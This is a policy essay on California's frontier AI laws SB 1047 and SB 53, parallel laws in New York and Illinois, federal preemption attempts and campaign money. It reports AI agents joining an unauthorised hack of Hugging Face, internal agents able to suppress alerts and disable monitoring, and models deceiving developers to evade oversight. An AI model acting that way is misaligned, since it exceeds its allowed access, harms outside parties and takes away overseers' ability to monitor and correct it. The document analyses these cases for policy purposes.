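Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed SB 1047, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The state's main business lobby, CalChamber (2024), thanked Governor Newsom for vetoing the bill, which it said would have "stifled AI innovation".

Newsom said he vetoed the bill partly because it covered only the most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used for risky purposes, and that it was not based on enough evidence about where AI was heading.

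The first two objections apply equally to SB 53, so they can't explain why Newsom signed it and vetoed the earlier bill. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, exempts smaller companies from most duties, and takes no more account of how customers use a model. The third objection is more convincing, because Newsom convened a group of experts after the veto, and SB 53 follows the report they published in June 2025. A badly chosen threshold also does less damage in a law that mostly requires disclosure than in one that makes developers liable for harm.

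The new bill had fewer opponents. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists Anthropic as a supporter. Two industry groups opposed the bill outright, and three others, including CalChamber, opposed it unless amended. OpenAI also fought it but changed its position within a year.

Wiener had already made large concessions. The committee lists thirteen changes made "to address opposition concerns". The changes removed the independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, so only the legislature can now do that.

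Another change removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises how few people still qualify. The special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something dangerous has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct and so may not help if the danger is legal.

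### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most leading developers already had a framework, so publishing one was easy, but the law added a penalty for breaking it.

Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation, accusing OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune reported that the framework required special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that the model had reached this risk level and that OpenAI had launched it without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

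This dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. A vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so the law gives companies a reason to be vague. Companies can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically required companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told the magazine that it was committed to enforcing state law.

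OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July was a harder test of SB 53. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 of the company's agents found an unauthorised message board and 700 of them joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. California learned the details from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and from outside investigators.

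SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This fourth kind excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The Institute for Law & AI considered whether the hack triggered a duty to report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, and found the answer "far from clear".

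SB 1047 would have made the case for a mandatory report much stronger, because it covered any incident in which a model's autonomous behaviour "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. OpenAI could still have argued that the hack did not raise that risk. SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, which the committee lists as a concession. That limit may be why the state never received a mandatory report.

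Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents companies reported in 2026. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised annual summaries until January 2027.

### The attorney general goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the hack, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of being a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. According to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), OpenAI knowingly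 developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

OpenAI says that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem and that Bonta has singled OpenAI out. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the hack. The court has not yet decided whether the accusations are true.

Public nuisance, an old and general legal doctrine, gives Bonta stronger remedies than SB 53 does. SB 53's penalty clause would let him seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not provide for making a company change its practices or surrender its profits. The best-known attempt to hold a frontier developer to account in California therefore depends heavily on law that is older than any AI bill.

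The lawsuit also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This fits SB 53's fourth category better than the hack does, because the agents were working inside the company. OpenAI would have had to report it if the agents had deceived the company and the risk of catastrophe was high enough.

The hack changed some positions. In August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The request may have been self-interested, since a rich company can afford strict rules more easily than its smaller rivals can. OpenAI was also under investigation soon afterwards and had good reason to look cooperative, so its request is weak evidence of how it would treat a bill with costly duties.

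Newsom's change was more striking. In an executive order of 18 September, he told state agencies to make recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill with versions of all three. The recommendations were due on the day Bonta sued. No California law currently requires frontier developers to give auditors access. Two other new state laws deal with audits, but one makes them voluntary and the other only registers auditors, starting in 2029.

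### New York and Illinois

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two large states have since passed laws that follow it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all rely on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
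|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Main addition | – | Incident reports within 72 hours; developers register with the state | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, reports that New York has already opened registration and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Like California's law, the RAISE Act was weakened before it was signed. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

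Illinois went further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California had twice dropped an audit requirement. A company that sells throughout the United States would have little reason to write separate safety procedures for Illinois, so an audit there could benefit people in every state.

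According to the Institute for Law & AI, none of the three laws would have guaranteed a report of the Hugging Face hack. A 72-hour reporting deadline applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition.

The legislators who wrote these laws do not think the laws are enough. After the hack, Senator Scott Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois called on leading companies to make an independently verified agreement to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, published by Wiener's office, quotes them as calling the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". The agreement would be voluntary, which suggests they doubted that their own states could soon require one.

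### Washington's attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Technology companies often argue for preemption because they prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but Congress can override state laws without putting much in their place.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. In December congressional leaders also left preemption of state AI laws out of the annual defence bill.

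President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The threat did not deter New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, or Illinois, which passed its law the following summer.

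Moses wrote that the task force was targeting California's laws, among others, in November 2026, but still listed SB 53 as current law. Neither Congress nor the courts had displaced it. Federal policy was also inconsistent. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from Trump while the Federal Trade Commission appeared to be stepping up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

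SB 53 lets California allow companies to follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports instead of its own. Preemption wouldn't necessarily weaken governance, since a federal law with audits and real penalties would bind the companies more tightly than California does. The danger for the states is a weak federal law that also forbids them to do more. Bonta has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because it has so often deadlocked over data protection and AI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

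### Campaign money and the midterms

Some AI companies and investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million. It chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

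In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, that the pro-safety groups did well, and that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

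Transformer also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A campaign group's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because a group can raise it by backing candidates who were already going to win. Voters' anger about electricity bills is also not evidence that they want limits on frontier training. The result at least shows that $100 million was not enough to make supporting AI safety laws politically dangerous, which could matter to legislators in other states who are thinking of copying Illinois.

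### Capture, or a first step?

Two accounts of SB 53 are common. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) presents it as a law that the technology industry weakened by lobbying. This is close to regulatory capture, in which the companies a law is meant to control shape it to suit themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a first step. On this view, governments have to act before they understand the risks of AI, so a sensible early law makes companies disclose evidence on which to base later ones.

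The capture account explains the text of SB 53 very well. Nearly every change on the committee's list moved the bill toward what the industry wanted. One of those changes may have left the state without a report on the most serious known incident of the following year.

The two accounts differ more in what they imply about later events. If companies had captured the process, other states should have copied the weak version or nothing, and the hack should have led to hearings but no new demands. Instead, Illinois added audits before the hack became public, Newsom reopened the question of kill switches after it, and Bonta sued. Capture also doesn't easily explain the attempts at preemption. There would be little reason to override a law that suited the whole industry, although some companies may have wanted to stop other states' AI laws more than this one.

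So the second account explains the events of 2026 better, but that evidence is limited. Newsom asked for recommendations, which he could ignore, and no auditor has yet examined a developer under the Illinois law. If California still has no mandatory audits by the end of 2028, after a hack by 700 agents and OpenAI's own request for tougher rules, the capture account will look much stronger.

### What disclosure can test

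Disclosure duties are a weak test of a state's capacity to bind large companies. They test whether it can get companies to put their safety plans in writing and send in reports, which even pessimists expect companies to do. It is harder for a state to discover that a company's conduct differs from its documents, and SB 53 gives California few ways to do so. The state has no auditors to send, and it receives only summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally.

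The duty to follow a published framework comes closest to a real limit. If OpenAI's framework had clearly required certain safeguards and a court had made the company withdraw a profitable model until it added them, that would have been good evidence that a state can control a frontier developer. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex produced no such order.

The law also does not cover many capable models. Kimi K3 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of California's threshold, so the law would impose no duties on Moonshot even if the company were based in California. Newsom complained about this gap in 2024 but accepted it in 2025. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027, but a lower threshold would not stop Californians from downloading weights published in China.

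### Grading the states

The ratios again compare the optimistic verdict with the pessimistic one.

| Event | Capacity | Will |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 vetoed | None (1) | Weak, for the pessimistic (1.5) |
| SB 53 signed, then extended by New York and Illinois | None (1) | Weak, for the optimistic (2) |
| Developers publish the required documents | Weak, for the optimistic (1.1) | None (1) |
| Preemption attempted but not achieved | None (1) | Weak, for the optimistic (1.3) |
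| California sues OpenAI | None yet (1) | Weak, for the optimistic (1.3) |
| Midterm results | None (1) | None (1) |

The veto had a probability of perhaps 0.4 if the optimists are right and 0.6 if the pessimists are. For the spread of SB 53, the probabilities seem to be about 0.6 and 0.3 respectively, because three large states acted against the wishes of the president and part of the industry, and one of them added a costly duty. A pessimist could raise the 0.3 to 0.5 by arguing that states will always pass laws that mainly require documents, which would lower the ratio of the two probabilities from 2 to 1.2.

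The combined ratio is low because the attempts at preemption are evidence for the pessimists, but the failure of those attempts is evidence for the optimists. The midterms get a ratio of 1 because a Democratic win was equally likely under either verdict.

Together the ratios favour the optimists on will by a factor of a little over 2, or about 1.4 with the pessimist's figure for the spread of the laws. They provide almost no evidence on capacity. Those who see control as time-limited would accept most of these figures, but would point out that Illinois will not hold its first audits until 2028. At the slowest rate of progress Barnett cites, if a model took 10²⁶ operations to train at the end of 2026, an equally capable one would take about a ninth as many by the end of 2028, far below the threshold in California's law.

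A ruling in California's case against OpenAI would be better evidence than anything in the table. If a judge ordered OpenAI to change how it tests its agents, the company would have to obey, appeal or move the tests out of the state. Any of these responses would reveal more about the state's capacity to bind the company than another published framework would.
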